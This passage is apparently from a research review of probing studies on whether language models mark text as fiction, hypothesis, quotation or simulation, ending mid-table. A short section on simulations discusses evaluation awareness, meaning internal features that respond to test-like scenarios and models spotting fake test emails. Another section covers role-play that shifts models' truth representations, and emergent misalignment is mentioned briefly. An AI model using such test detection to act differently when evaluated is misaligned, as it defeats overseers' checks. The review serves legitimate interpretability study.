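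The argument about prediction doesn't depend on that corpus. Ravfogel and colleagues work it out for texts of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can tell from the first attribute which kind of text it is reading. If there are very many possible attributes, this lowers its average loss on the second attribute (the penalty for giving the actual token a low probability) by

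H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is 1 bit when half of the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer transformer eventually learned the distinction. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and after about 7,500 a linear classifier could tell true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer when the first half of the text was false.

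Llama-3-8B, which learned from ordinary text, behaves similarly. When it completed a sentence about which language someone speaks, the correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues don't discuss fiction, so extending their argument to fiction is an inference. In one respect, the argument fits fiction better than falsehood. Only 2% of the event mentions in the news articles are certain-false, whereas nearly every sentence of a novel belongs to the same story, so a single bit marking the text as fiction would stay useful for hundreds of pages. The best predictions also differ in novels. *Generative AI & Fictionality* tested two BERT models on passages from novels that neither had seen. The model trained only on Wikipedia guessed 54% of the hidden words correctly, and the one trained on Wikipedia and novels guessed 66%,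 an estimated gain of 1.03 bits per word. However, this gain comes from training on novels, not from knowing that the current passage is from one.

A model could probably predict most text about as well without representing whether it is fictional. A first-person novel and a memoir call for much the same pronouns, tenses and dialogue, so telling them apart would improve few predictions. The mechanism in the four-token texts doesn't easily extend to stories either. In those texts, attention adds the vectors for the subject and the attribute, and the sum is smaller when the two match a memorised fact because they nearly cancel. Normalisation then turns this difference in size into one that a linear classifier can detect. But a model has no memorised fact about how long Oren kept his lighthouse, so it has nothing to compare his eleven winters with. Any signal for a story like his must come from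 something else, most likely the way it is told.

### Components that respond to narrative

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model that respond to narrativity. They defined narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5: agency (whether a few clear characters act and experience things), event sequencing (whether the events follow one another in time) and world building (whether a reader can imagine being there).

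Liu and colleagues took their texts from NarraDetect, a dataset of five-sentence passages from 18 genres, with a median length of 104 words. Eleven of the genres are narrative, such as fairy tales, novels and memoirs. The other seven include legal contracts, scientific abstracts and US Supreme Court decisions. Three trained annotators had already rated 394 of the passages, and the researchers had three language models rate another 13,530. On the 394 passages, the models' ratings had rank correlations of about 0.8 or higher with the annotators'.

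They studied three open models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and considered three kinds of component. Attention heads are the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. Neurons are single units inside the feed-forward networks. Sparse autoencoder features come from a separate network trained without labels to rebuild a model's activations from a few active components, each corresponding to a direction in activation space.

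Liu and colleagues averaged each component's activity over the tokens of each passage. They kept the components whose averages had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity across the 13,530 passages.

A correlation doesn't show that a component affects the model's predictions, so they also ablated the selected components by setting their contribution to zero. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting the 394 passages with human ratings, which had not been used to select the components. The table shows how strongly this increase in loss correlated with narrativity. The numbers in brackets are the sizes of the ablated sets.

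| Ablated components | GPT-2-Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Random sets of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | about 0 (2) | 0.13 (3) | 0.27 (28) | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Neurons | 0.84 (2,534) | 0.65 (3,470) | 0.65 (4,157) | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.83 (695) | 0.86 (2,529) | 0.84 (1,211) | 0.01 to 0.07 |

Ablating the selected neurons or features did more damage on more narrative passages, but the damage from ablating random ones did not increase in this way. The result for attention heads is weak in Llama and Gemma and absent in GPT-2. Very few heads passed the threshold, and Liu and colleagues warn that their selection method may favour some kinds of component.

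Random sets are a fairly weak comparison, though. Ablating a component that is more active on narrative passages removes more activity there, so it should do more damage there whatever the component responds to. Neurons chosen for their response to the past tense or personal pronouns might give similar numbers.

The features' descriptions suggest that some of the features may not be responding to narrative. Another model wrote these descriptions for Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features. Many mention characters, emotions or actions, but one Gemma feature with a correlation of 0.86 is described as "punctuation and sentence endings", and Llama has a similar feature at 0.81. The format of the dataset may be the cause. Every passage has five sentences, so sentence endings make up a larger share of the tokens when the sentences are short, and a feature that is active only at sentence endings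 gets a higher average. If stories have shorter sentences than contracts and court decisions, which seems likely, such a feature would pass the threshold without responding to anything narrative.

Liu and colleagues also measured the selected components while the models were writing. They used 450 pairs of prompts that differ only in the requested genre, such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher", covering 90 topics in five phrasings each. In Gemma and Llama, the components were more active during stories than during explanations. GPT-2 was excluded because its writing was too incoherent.

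Ablating the selected features made the output much less narrative. Two other language models rated the output, and the average of the three ratings fell by 1.5 points for Gemma and 1.3 for Llama, compared with 0.4 and 0.1 when random features were ablated. Ablating the selected attention heads had little more effect than ablating random ones. In one example, when prompted for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama wrote about swerving to avoid a car and hitting a pothole. Without the features most closely tied to agency, it wrote that repairing a bicycle takes patience and began to list the steps.

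The features also contributed to reading. Removing them lowered accuracy at choosing the right ending for short English stories by 9.1 percentage points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama, compared with random ablation, but caused no comparable drop on elementary science questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses facts over common misconceptions, accuracy rose by 2.8 points in Gemma and 2.5 in Llama. This gain would fit the idea that models fill gaps in their knowledge with stories, but two other tests of unsupported claims gave mixed results.

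The study neither establishes nor rules out a signal for fiction. NarraDetect's narrative genres include biographies, histories and memoirs, and a component that responded identically to memoirs and novels could have passed all of these tests. The bicycle story would read the same if it had really happened. But all the novels, fables and fairy tales in the dataset are classed as narrative, so a component that responded only to fiction could also have reached a correlation of 0.5 with narrativity.

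Liu and colleagues also didn't train a probe. They selected components individually by correlation and ablated hundreds or thousands of them together, which doesn't yield a single direction to test on new texts. But each sparse autoencoder feature is a direction, and many track narrativity closely, so a linear probe for narrativity would probably do well on these models.

### Statements about fictional places, drugs and words

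A study of truth probes comes closer to fiction, though its texts aren't stories. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, examined how cleanly sixteen open models separate true statements from everything else. Their statements concern the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. For each subject there were five kinds of item, illustrated here with cities:

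- true: "The city of Surat is located in India";
- false: "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic";
- fictional: "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is true only in a cartoon;
- synthetic: "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", with names from a name generator that Dies and colleagues take to be absent from any training data;
- noise: random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations, and no text behind them.

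Their probe draws a linear boundary, like logistic regression, but places it as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. It also uses the activations of many tokens in a statement instead of one. They first trained it to separate true statements from the other four kinds. They then moved one kind, such as the fictional statements, into the "true" class, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many genuinely true statements it classified differently.

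The number of classifications that change depends on where the relabelled items lie. If they are mixed in with ordinary statements, the boundary has to turn a long way to include them, and many classifications change. A small adjustment is enough if they form a separate group.

| Subject | Relabelled as true | Number of items | Distance from true statements | True statements with a changed verdict |
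|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | synthetic | 1,752 | 0.58 | 4.8% |
| Cities | fictional | 700 | 2.28 | 1.1% |
| Cities | noise | 795 | 1.37 | 2.8% |
| Drugs | synthetic | 1,000 | 0.44 | 12.2% |
| Drugs | fictional | 804 | 1.30 | 1.3% |
| Drugs | noise | 771 | 1.30 | 4.2% |
| Words | synthetic | 3,500 | 0.33 | 40.6% |
| Words | fictional | 2,448 | 1.41 | 8.2% |
| Words | noise | 1,095 | 1.09 | 7.3% |

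The fourth column gives the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the activation values of one group would have to shift to match those of another. False statements are closest to true ones, at 0.40 for cities, 0.29 for drugs and 0.14 for words, and synthetic statements are only a little further away. Fictional statements are at least as far from true ones as random noise is, though for cities and drugs they changed the boundary less than noise did. In these models, a linear boundary can easily separate statements about fictional things from ordinary true and false ones.

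Group size could explain some of the gap between synthetic and fictional statements. There were two and a half times as many synthetic city statements as fictional ones, so the synthetic ones had more influence on the new boundary. But size can't be the main explanation, because the two drug groups were nearly equal in size and the synthetic group still changed about nine times as many verdicts as the fictional group.

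The 40.6% figure for words is less reliable. The original probe accepted only about 70% of the true word definitions, compared with 94% of the true city statements, so its boundary was poor. When the synthetic statements changed class, 47% of the definitions it had accepted were no longer classified as true. In the paper's supplement, which covers twenty-one models, the rate of such reversals is almost always below 10%. Synthetic statements still often caused more reversals there than fictional ones for drugs and words, so the evidence is stronger for the ordering than for the size of the effect.

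### Is it familiarity?

Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Norminsk never appears in a model's training data, but Bikini Bottom probably appears many times, always in connection with a cartoon, so the model has had the chance to form a stable representation of it.

Their supplement also measures familiarity as the average probability that the models assigned to the key words of each statement. True and false statements scored highest, synthetic ones lowest, and fictional ones in between. Yet fictional statements lie roughly three to four times as far from the true statements as synthetic ones do, whereas familiarity alone would place them between the two. Familiarity may explain why fictional statements group together, but something else must explain their distance from the true statements.

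The models may associate these names with fiction, as Dies and colleagues interpret the result. The wording could also explain it. All the statements follow the same templates, but the name generator imitated the letter patterns of real names, while the fictional words come from sources such as Na'vi, Dothraki and Roald Dahl's invented vocabulary. Dies and colleagues reply that the letter patterns of fictional and real names differ least for cities, where the distance in activations is greatest. They also generated synthetic names from the letter patterns of the fictional ones, which partly controls for spelling.

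However, the city statements also differ in how they end. The true and false ones end in the name of a country. For the fictional ones, Dies and colleagues chose the most specific region available, so the statement about Quahog, the town in *Family Guy*, ends in "Rhode Island" rather than "the United States". Other fictional statements end in an ocean or an invented country. The distances in the table come from the last token of each statement, which can carry information about the place just named. Marks and Tegmark had a similar problem when statements ending in "China" grouped together. Adding true and false statements about real towns in Rhode Island, Kansas and other states would show how much of the distance comes from the ending.

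Even with better controls, the result would concern fictional content rather than a fictional frame. The sentence about Bikini Bottom appears with no story around it, and a magazine article about cartoons could contain the same sentence at depth 0. The story of Oren's lighthouse is fiction but mentions nobody famous and nothing impossible. A probe that had learned to recognise well-known fictional names might label a film review as fiction and miss the lighthouse story.

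### Probes trained on fiction labels

A probe trained on passages labelled fiction or non-fiction would address the question more directly. As of October 2026, there seems to be no such published probe, or at least no well-known one. Liu and colleagues review earlier work on stories inside language models, which deals with incoherence, characters and plot.

The closest study is *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026), which trained a linear probe to sort 5,088 tokens from fiction into time, space, causality, character and "others". It included no non-fiction, so there was no comparison text to match for length, wording or source. A probe that finds characters in a novel may find people in a biography just as easily. The study also split its data into training and test sets by token, so words from the same sentence could end up in both.

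NarraDetect would be a reasonable place to start. It contains memoirs and contemporary novels, with an average of about 750 passages per genre. A researcher could use Liu and colleagues' ratings to pair each memoir passage with a novel passage that has the same scores for agency, event sequencing and world building, so that narrativity, the main confound, no longer predicts the label. The pairs should also match in word count, because five-sentence passages vary in length. Source is harder to control, since memoirs and novels come from different books, but using authors who have written both would help.

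A probe could score perfectly on those pairs just by detecting the format of the files. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with 100% accuracy, but differences in format explained the whole result.

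## Do hypotheticals, quotations and simulations share that signal?

Evidence about other frames could partly make up for the missing fiction probes, but only if a language model represents all frames in a similar way. A model might have a single direction for "not asserted as real", so a probe trained on hypotheticals would also detect stories, or it might represent each kind of frame separately. Most of the relevant studies cover one kind of frame, and several measure a related property rather than the frame itself.

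### Impossible events

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how models represent whether an event could happen. They used four categories:

- probable, such as chilling a drink using ice;
- improbable, such as chilling a drink using snow;
- impossible, such as chilling a drink using fire, which breaks a law of nature;
- inconceivable, such as chilling a drink using yesterday, which makes too little sense to be possible or impossible in any world.

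Their main dataset consists of minimal pairs, sentences that are almost identical but belong to different categories. "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" is impossible, for example, and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" is inconceivable. For each two categories, Lepori and colleagues ran a model on both sentences of every pair, took the activations r₊ and r₋ at the final full stop, and averaged the differences over all n pairs:

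v = (1/n) Σ (r₊ − r₋)

Their modal difference vector is a difference-in-means direction built from matched sentences. To classify a new pair, they projected both sentences onto the vector and checked whether the right one scored higher. This is easier than labelling a single sentence because it needs no cut-off. They used cross-validation on the main dataset to choose the layer, then tested the vectors on three other datasets.

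They compared the vectors with three baselines: the total log-probability the model gave each sentence, the main directions of variation in its activations on Wikipedia text, and random directions. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability at separating every pair of categories in the test datasets, and they beat the other two baselines. In smaller models the results were mixed, and sentence probability separated probable from inconceivable events better than the vectors did.

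Two of the test datasets contain pairs designed to defeat simple strategies. In one, both sentences use the same words, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so word counts can't distinguish them. In the other, the inconceivable sentence contains the more closely related word, which misled the probability baseline. For example, research funded by a microscope is inconceivable, while research funded by a traveler is only improbable, but "microscope" is more closely related to "research". The vectors handled both kinds of pair, which no baseline did.

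The distinctions also appeared in a consistent order. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Lepori and colleagues found this order as model size increased, from earlier to later layers, and over the training of one 7-billion-parameter model.

The vectors agree fairly well with people's judgements. Only 5% of participants thought it possible that someone is about to clean a cloud. A classifier using the vectors from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, gave a probability of 9%, and one using sentence probability gave 57%. The vector between probable and improbable correlated closely with people's ratings of how likely an event is. The vector between impossible and inconceivable correlated with how easily people could picture the event.

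Lepori and colleagues also tried steering two small models by adding the vectors to their activations. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with a tape measure or a ruler. With the vector for impossible events, its completions included a telescope and a microscope. The unsteered model also assigned lower probability to steered text than to unsteered text, and the lowest to text steered with the vector for inconceivable events. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They compared steering with these vectors only to no steering, and adding a random vector of the same size might also lower the text's probability. With the inconceivable vector, Gemma's completions also included "smile" and "team" for prompts about feeding a child and fixing a car. The vector may partly represent abstract nouns, since the inconceivable sentences used to make it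 contained words like "sigh".

An impossible event is not the same thing as a hypothetical frame, as the drink example shows.

| | Probable event | Impossible event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Someone chilled a drink using ice. | Someone chilled a drink using fire. |
| Hypothetical | Suppose someone chilled a drink using ice. | Suppose someone chilled a drink using fire. |

The vectors separate sentences by plausibility, but a probe for hypotheticals would have to separate them by framing. The sentences in the study are plain statements, so their depth is 0 even when they describe something impossible. The results still matter for designing a frame probe because they show that models have a linear signal for implausibility. In any dataset where the hypotheticals are less plausible than the facts, that signal could be mistaken for a frame signal.

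### Quotation

Researchers were studying how neural networks track quotation before transformers existed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or the Linux source code. They looked most closely at LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one character at a time and carry information forward in memory cells. One cell switched on inside quotation marks and could follow a quotation for about 230 characters, although training could not directly link characters more than 100 apart. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones.

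That cell is about the simplest linear signal a network could have, since a probe would need only one non-zero weight to read it. But it may have tracked only punctuation, because a cell can switch on at an opening quotation mark and off at a closing one without any information about who is vouching for the words.

Not all quotations have quotation marks around them. Zhang and Liu (2021), in *DirectQuote*, a dataset of quotations from news articles, distinguish three types:

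| Type | Example | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The minister said, "The bridge is safe." | around everything she said |
| Indirect | The minister said that the bridge was safe. | none |
| Mixed | The minister said that the bridge was "as safe as any in Europe". | around part of it |

Writers also put quotation marks around words they use ironically or want to distance themselves from. Zhang and Liu found only 10,279 direct quotations in 19,706 paragraphs containing quotation marks, partly because they required each quotation to contain at least one full clause.

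Indirect speech is therefore the real test of a quotation probe, because a probe that relied on punctuation would miss it. It also allows pairs that differ in only one word, such as "The inspector claimed that the bridge was closed" and "The inspector noticed that the bridge was closed". Only "claimed" opens a frame, because a writer who uses "noticed" accepts that the bridge was closed. The probe could still rely on the verb, so the researcher would have to test it on verbs that were not in its training data, such as "alleged" and "forgot".

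### Reported belief

"Anna believes the cup is blue" works much like indirect speech. The writer vouches that Anna has the belief, but not that the cup is blue. Several groups have probed language models for beliefs to find out whether the models can keep track of what other people think.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct to estimate whether a belief holds from a given person's perspective. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to twelve Pythia and Llama-2 models and added control tasks. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Bortoletto and colleagues followed each story with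 a statement of belief and trained logistic regression probes on the activation at the last token. They used two sets of labels, which marked whether the belief is right from Noor's perspective and from that of an all-knowing observer.

Probes decoded the observer's perspective easily, with 95% accuracy even in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and close to 100% in larger ones, often from the first layers. Noor's perspective was harder to decode, with about 80% accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 60% in a Pythia model of similar size. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in smaller models, by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

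In one control task, Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, and accuracy fell to chance. In another, they reduced the activations to a few principal components, so that the probe had fewer weights to memorise examples with, and it usually kept most of its accuracy. They conclude that the models' representations of belief are not by-products of spurious correlations. The controls don't support such a strong conclusion, for the same reason that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can't rule out length. A surface cue seems quite likely for the observer's perspective, because 95% accuracy in such a small model is hard to explain by reasoning about the story. For example, the probe might be detecting which milk the story mentioned last.

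Accuracy for Noor's perspective also depended on the prompt. It generally fell when Bortoletto and colleagues put ten random tokens before the statement or added a belief from an unrelated story. It fell even when they specified that the statement was about the end of the story, but rose when they stated Noor's initial belief. Accuracy for the observer's perspective was much more stable, at around 95% with the unrelated belief.

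These probes distinguish correct beliefs from incorrect ones. Both labels occur with statements of belief, so the probes don't detect the frame itself. The results suggest that some models represent what a character believes separately from what is true in the story, but not that they mark the text as a belief.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, come closer to measuring presence. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A linear probe on the activations of the colour words identified which clause each word came from with perfect accuracy at every layer from 1 to 28, and was near chance with shuffled labels. However, the probe may have recognised only the words "believes" and "In reality", since its score was already perfect in the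 first layer and a single layer of attention can pass information from those words to the colour word.

Steele and colleagues' experiments on how models choose between the two colours are more informative. They looked at the last token of the question for small subspaces (sets of a few directions) that control whether a model answers with Anna's colour or the real one. The subspace that switched the answer to Anna's colour was nearly perpendicular to the one that switched it to the real colour, and using either in place of the other produced at most 28% of the effect. If the models used one direction with "real" at one end and "not real" at the other, the two subspaces should have largely coincided. The subspace for Anna's colour also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it was not specific to one verb.

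### Simulations and tests

The closest research to simulation concerns evaluation awareness. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes internal features that respond to fake or test-like scenarios. These features could belong to a general signal for unreality, but they could also respond to implausible details or, like some evaluation probes, to format.

Suspecting a test is also different from recognising a simulation. The prompt "Act as a departures board" makes its frame explicit, but a test scenario usually hides that it is a test. Suppose a model receives an email from a manager who doesn't exist. The email presents its contents as fact, so it is labelled 0, like Janet Cooke's invented article. A model that detects the fake has detected a deception rather than a frame. Telling a model that it is talking to an evaluator, as Heidari and colleagues did, doesn't open a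 frame either, because the evaluator's questions can be sincere. Researchers could connect this work to simulation by checking whether the same features respond to announced role-play and to stories that nobody would mistake for a real request.

### Training on one frame and testing on another

A direct test of whether frames share a signal is to train a probe on each kind, test it on all the others, and compare the probes' directions. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, did much of this for nine kinds of context: paintings, films, dreams, beliefs, reported speech, hypotheticals, possibilities and two kinds of statement about the past. A typical text described a cup as blue in reality and green in a painting, then ended by mentioning the cup again. They used three open models with about 3 billion parameters each.

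Each context had a direction that separated it from reality. The average cosine between these directions was 0.29 to 0.33 in Qwen2.5-3B and Pythia-2.8b, and 0.46 in Falcon3-3B. Probes trained on one context and tested on another scored about 0.60 in Qwen and Pythia and 0.76 in Falcon3. Chance is presumably 0.5, since each probe chooses between reality and one alternative.

Probes transferred much better between similar contexts. Steele and colleagues sorted the contexts into four groups: fiction (paintings, films and dreams), reports (beliefs and speech), hypotheticals and possibilities, and the past. Probes scored 0.89 to 0.92 on other contexts in the same group, but only 0.53 to 0.76 on contexts in other groups, depending on the model. The lowest score is barely better than guessing. Wording could explain some of the grouping, because statements about the past share a tense and "In the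 painting" closely resembles "In the movie".

The cosines are also weaker evidence for a shared signal than they seem. Suppose that reality, paintings and beliefs are all equally far from one another in activation space. They then form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from reality to the other two are 60° apart and have a cosine of 0.5. A component shared by everything unreal would bring paintings and beliefs closer together and raise the cosine above 0.5. The measured averages are all below 0.5. Noisy estimates and differences in wording both lower cosines, so a weak shared component remains possible, but these averages aren't evidence for one.

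Steele and colleagues base their case for a shared mechanism mainly on interventions. They trained a subspace to control the model's answer for one context, then applied it unchanged to others. It switched the answer in 79% to 92% of cases in the other contexts, compared with 100% for the context it was trained on and 28% to 38% for random subspaces. Subspaces trained on paintings, the only fictional context in this experiment, transferred least well. The subspaces differ from probe directions. In Qwen, a difference-in-means direction between the painting and reality did no better than a random one.

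The models may represent which context a fact belongs to, whether or not that context is real. Whatever these contexts share can't be unreality, because the past is one of them, and someone who says "yesterday the flower was blue" is asserting that it was. A subspace trained on statements about the past also worked on statements about the future in 81% to 90% of cases. However, a subspace that simply carried the colour of the answer might also transfer. Steele and colleagues ruled this out for paintings by using a differently coloured object as the source, but they don't describe the same check for transfer between contexts. They also leave open whether any two contexts other than reality have separate subspaces, as belief and reality do.

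The table shows which comparisons between the four kinds of frame they have made.

| Frames compared | Probe transfer | Transfer of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Story and hypothetical | yes, with paintings, films and dreams as the fiction | yes, with paintings as the fiction |
| Story and quotation | yes, with reported speech | only with belief in place of quotation |
| Hypothetical and quotation | yes, with reported speech | only with belief in place of quotation |
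| Simulation and any other frame | no | no |

The completed comparisons use single sentences built from templates, not actual stories. A fuller test would add short stories, direct quotations and announced simulations, with at least two wordings for each kind of frame. The second wording is needed to interpret the cosines, because Noël found a cosine of only 0.37 between directions built from differently worded announcements of an evaluation. A cosine of 0.3 between stories and hypotheticals could therefore be due to wording alone. The test should also keep true past-tense statements, such as statements about yesterday, as a comparison. If models have a signal for "not asserted as real", a probe trained on stories should transfer to hypotheticals almost as well as to stories framed in different words, and clearly better than to the past-tense statements.

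## Does a fictional frame change how the model represents facts?

Truth probes offer indirect evidence about frames. Suppose a model is given the claim that a civilisation lives inside the sun, once in a story and once in a role-play where the model itself has insisted on it. If a truth probe scores the claim differently in the two cases, the model's activations must differ too. This could be because only the story is openly fiction, but it could also be because of length, speaker or tone. The scores don't show which of these is responsible, because nobody trained the probe to detect frames.

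Almost any preceding text changes the truth direction to some extent. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared the truth directions of four models with and without a relevant passage, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. The two directions were almost perpendicular in the early layers and much closer in the middle layers, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model knew changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it. A shift after a story is therefore informative only when compared with the shift after other text.

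### The margin score and opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared stories with role-play, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. A language model wrote the questions and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct, and the researchers checked the questions by hand. "Yes" was correct as often as "no", so a probe couldn't succeed by favouring one word.

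They gave Gemma every question twice, once with each answer already filled in, and saved the activation at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression probe on generic questions to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. To summarise its performance on a set of questions, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here aᵢ⁺ is the correct answer to question qᵢ, aᵢ⁻ is the incorrect one, and φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid. If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3 instead. A negative margin means the probe mostly ranks incorrect answers above correct ones.

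The subtraction also removes anything the two answers share. If a story lowered both scores by 4, the margin would stay the same. A fiction probe is meant to detect a signal that marks everything in a story as unreal, and such a signal could therefore be present without affecting the margin.

In the first test, a short conversation, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The probe then separated correct from incorrect answers much less well, and after two examples of reversed answers, it scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. A direction trained on ethical questions also reversed. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe had probably learned to detect the answer Gemma was supposed to give, which in ordinary conversation is nearly always the correct one.

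Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on two versions of each generic question, one with an empty prompt and one after the opposite-day conversation. In both versions, they labelled answers by whether they were actually true. The expected answer was now true in one version and false in the other, so it no longer predicted the label. They used this more robust direction for the main experiments.

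### Reversal during role-play

The sturdier direction still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither, but Lampinen and colleagues replayed both as though it had. The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The result was similar when Gemma itself took part in the consciousness conversation.

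Gemma's answers changed in much the same way.

| Questions | Accuracy with an empty prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

This parallel suggests that the direction may still partly track the answer Gemma is expected to give. Training on opposite day removed that link for one explicit instruction, but a conversation can make a false answer likely without any instruction. The margin for generic questions stayed stable, however, so Gemma isn't simply treating the whole conversation as unreliable. That margin should have fallen if Gemma carried forward a single bit for whether a text is reliable, as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis might suggest.

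Another experiment separated the role from the topic by using a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model disagreed about whether they were conscious. After the first few turns, the margin swung back and forth with the side the model took. Vocabulary and length cannot easily explain these swings, since most of the preceding text stayed the same between turns. Late in the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin then moved part of the way back, but not above zero.

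The effect was somewhat weaker in Gemma 3 12B and nearly absent in Gemma 3 4B. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal on opposite day. That model was unsuitable for the longer conversations because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even with an empty prompt.

### After an explicit story

To test fiction, Lampinen and colleagues used conversations in which the user asks for a story, the model's reply contains it, and the user then asks the test questions. They had Gemini 2.5 write two science-fiction stories. The margin hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test, but still much less than in the role-play conversations. They suggest that models adapt less to a story than to role-play because the story's pretence is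 more explicit.

Two stories are very little evidence for this, and they differ from the conversations in more than explicitness. In a conversation the model makes claims in its own voice over several turns, while a story is a single reply. The topics also differ, since the physics of the sun is settled and the consciousness of language models is not. The second story is a closer match for the consciousness conversation, but it is only one example.

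The story and the conversations also differ in timing. The story is over when the user asks the questions, so the questions have depth 0 by the definition used here, but nothing marks the end of the role in the conversations. The shift may therefore be smaller for the story because the frame has closed, rather than because it is explicit. A researcher could test this by having a character ask the questions inside the story, and by clearly announcing the end of a role-play before asking them.

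A small shift doesn't show that Gemma represented the story as fiction. It may have done so and represented the story's claims separately from real facts, or the story may have had little effect on it. A mock news report of the same length about the same civilisation would help distinguish these explanations. If the report shifted the margin much more than the story did, that would be good evidence that Gemma's activations reflect the frame.

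### Steering at different points

The direction used for the margin score comes from activations at the answer, which is too late to influence that answer. For their steering experiment, Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a different direction to predict, from the activation just before the answer, whether the correct answer was "yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras with an empty prompt, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation.

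The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation, where steering pushed the answers the same way before and after. Success late in one conversation therefore doesn't guarantee success late in another. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiment can't establish that the truth direction from the margin tests affects behaviour, because the two directions come from different token positions.

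### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated key experiments on Qwen 3 8B. Their 15 main personas were ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types from particular periods, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Researchers can establish fairly well which false claims historical figures would have accepted, which is harder to do for most fictional characters.

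For each persona, Sturgeon and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write 120 statements in each of several categories. Four of these categories cover the possible combinations of whether a statement is true today and whether the persona would accept it. The examples are for Darwin in 1882 and come from the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong.

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
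|---|---|---|
| False today | era-believed: the luminiferous aether transmits light | era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | era-true: species evolve by natural selection | era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements, which are all false and cover matching topics. The researchers induced the personas with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation), with up to 32 first-person biographical questions and answers, or by fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. They also used Open Character Training, which is more intensive and trains the model on a written account of the character's voice and worldview.

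For contrast, the paper studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. The main examples were models trained on bad medical advice. These models were tested on 13 categories of statement, including denials of historical atrocities, praise for their perpetrators and harmless factual controls.

They trained truth probes on statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets and rescaled the scores so that the average false statement got 0 and the average true one got 1. In a separate test, they put a false claim in the model's previous turn and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They counted how often the model stood by the claim, and how often it relied on the claim when answering a related question.

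| Llama 3.3 70B after | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
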